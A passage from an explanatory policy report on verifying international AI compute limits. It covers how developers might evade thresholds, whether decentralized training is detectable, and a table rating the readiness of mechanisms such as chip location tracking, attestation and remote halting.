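Developers can also avoid a compute threshold with existing techniques. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. They could instead fine-tune a model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, or let a finished model reason for longer, which takes no extra training. A rule covering every large training run, whether or not the model is released, would address the first method if the evaluator could find the hidden model, but it would not address fine-tuning or longer reasoning.

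MIRI's proposal addresses the problem directly, since its ban on research that undermines verification would presumably cover more efficient training methods. But a chip registry cannot detect algorithm research done on a whiteboard, so enforcing the ban would mean monitoring researchers, which would strengthen the objection about surveillance. Fist and colleagues would instead base limits on how far AI has automated AI research. Ansari concludes that compute limits will eventually need to be combined with tests of what models can do, which makes the attested safety tests described earlier more important.

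Another objection is that training may no longer need one big data centre. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes. Small sites that communicate so rarely might not produce the building-wide power rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues used to detect training. Splitting a run can also defeat reporting rules. Training BLOOM took 5.8×10^23 operations, which could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each.

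Training scattered across multiple sites still needs chips. According to Alexander, the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model and used specialised AI chips. A registry could still count those chips, even if satellites and power meters could not find the sites. Scattered training is therefore a bigger problem for cloud companies, which can monitor only their own customers, than for proposals that track every chip. It would become more serious for everyone if developers could train leading models on consumer hardware.

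### What is ready

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The mechanisms a treaty needs most were among the least developed. Later developments have made some of the ratings out of date, as the table shows.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Position in December 2026 | Where it would be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Near-term | Part of US export rules since November | Cloud companies |
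| Location tracking by software | Near-term | In commercial use, but imprecise | Chip exports, Plan A, MIRI's agreement |
| Recognising training from power and other signals | Deployable with honest customers, near-term against cheats | Researchers have measured false alarms and tested disguises, on single GPUs and in simulations | Cloud companies, treaties |
| Attesting what a chip runs | Requires R&D | Available for groups of 8 GPUs and piloted for safety tests, but not shown for large training runs | Chip exports, Plan A |
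| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters | Plan A, MIRI's agreement |
| Operation meters built into chips | Requires R&D | Still at the design stage | Chip exports, MIRI's agreement |
| Remote halting | Requires R&D, and speculative politically | Still at the design stage | Plan A |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Unchanged | Plan A, other treaties |

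NVIDIA's tool changes location tracking less than it appears to, because it relies on a program that the customer installs. It suits an honest company that wants to satisfy an auditor, but a smuggler would have good reason to interfere with it. Ansari's separate rating of "requires R&D" for tamper-resistant tracking hardware still seems right.

Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that assume unfinished technology already works. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, avoided this mistake. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes a clause that would require location checks within 180 days, but only with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

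The proposal for cloud companies could start soonest of the five, because it needs mostly records and legal powers. Plan A could begin with registration and inspections. Alexander accepts that the halting software might not be ready in time and that cruder switches might be needed at first.

Developing new chips is the slowest part. If work began now, the development times given earlier suggest that meters built into chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that to last until between 2032 and 2036. Strict export controls could shorten this period by pushing China to develop its own chips faster. The bills now before Congress carry the same risk.

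In Plan A's own scenario, politicians do not take the plan seriously until 2028 or 2029. If chip development were delayed until 2029, the meters would not become widespread until sometime between mid-2034 and 2037, which may be too late to require them everywhere. This is a good reason to fund Ammann and Dalrymple's proposed research before anyone has agreed on a treaty.
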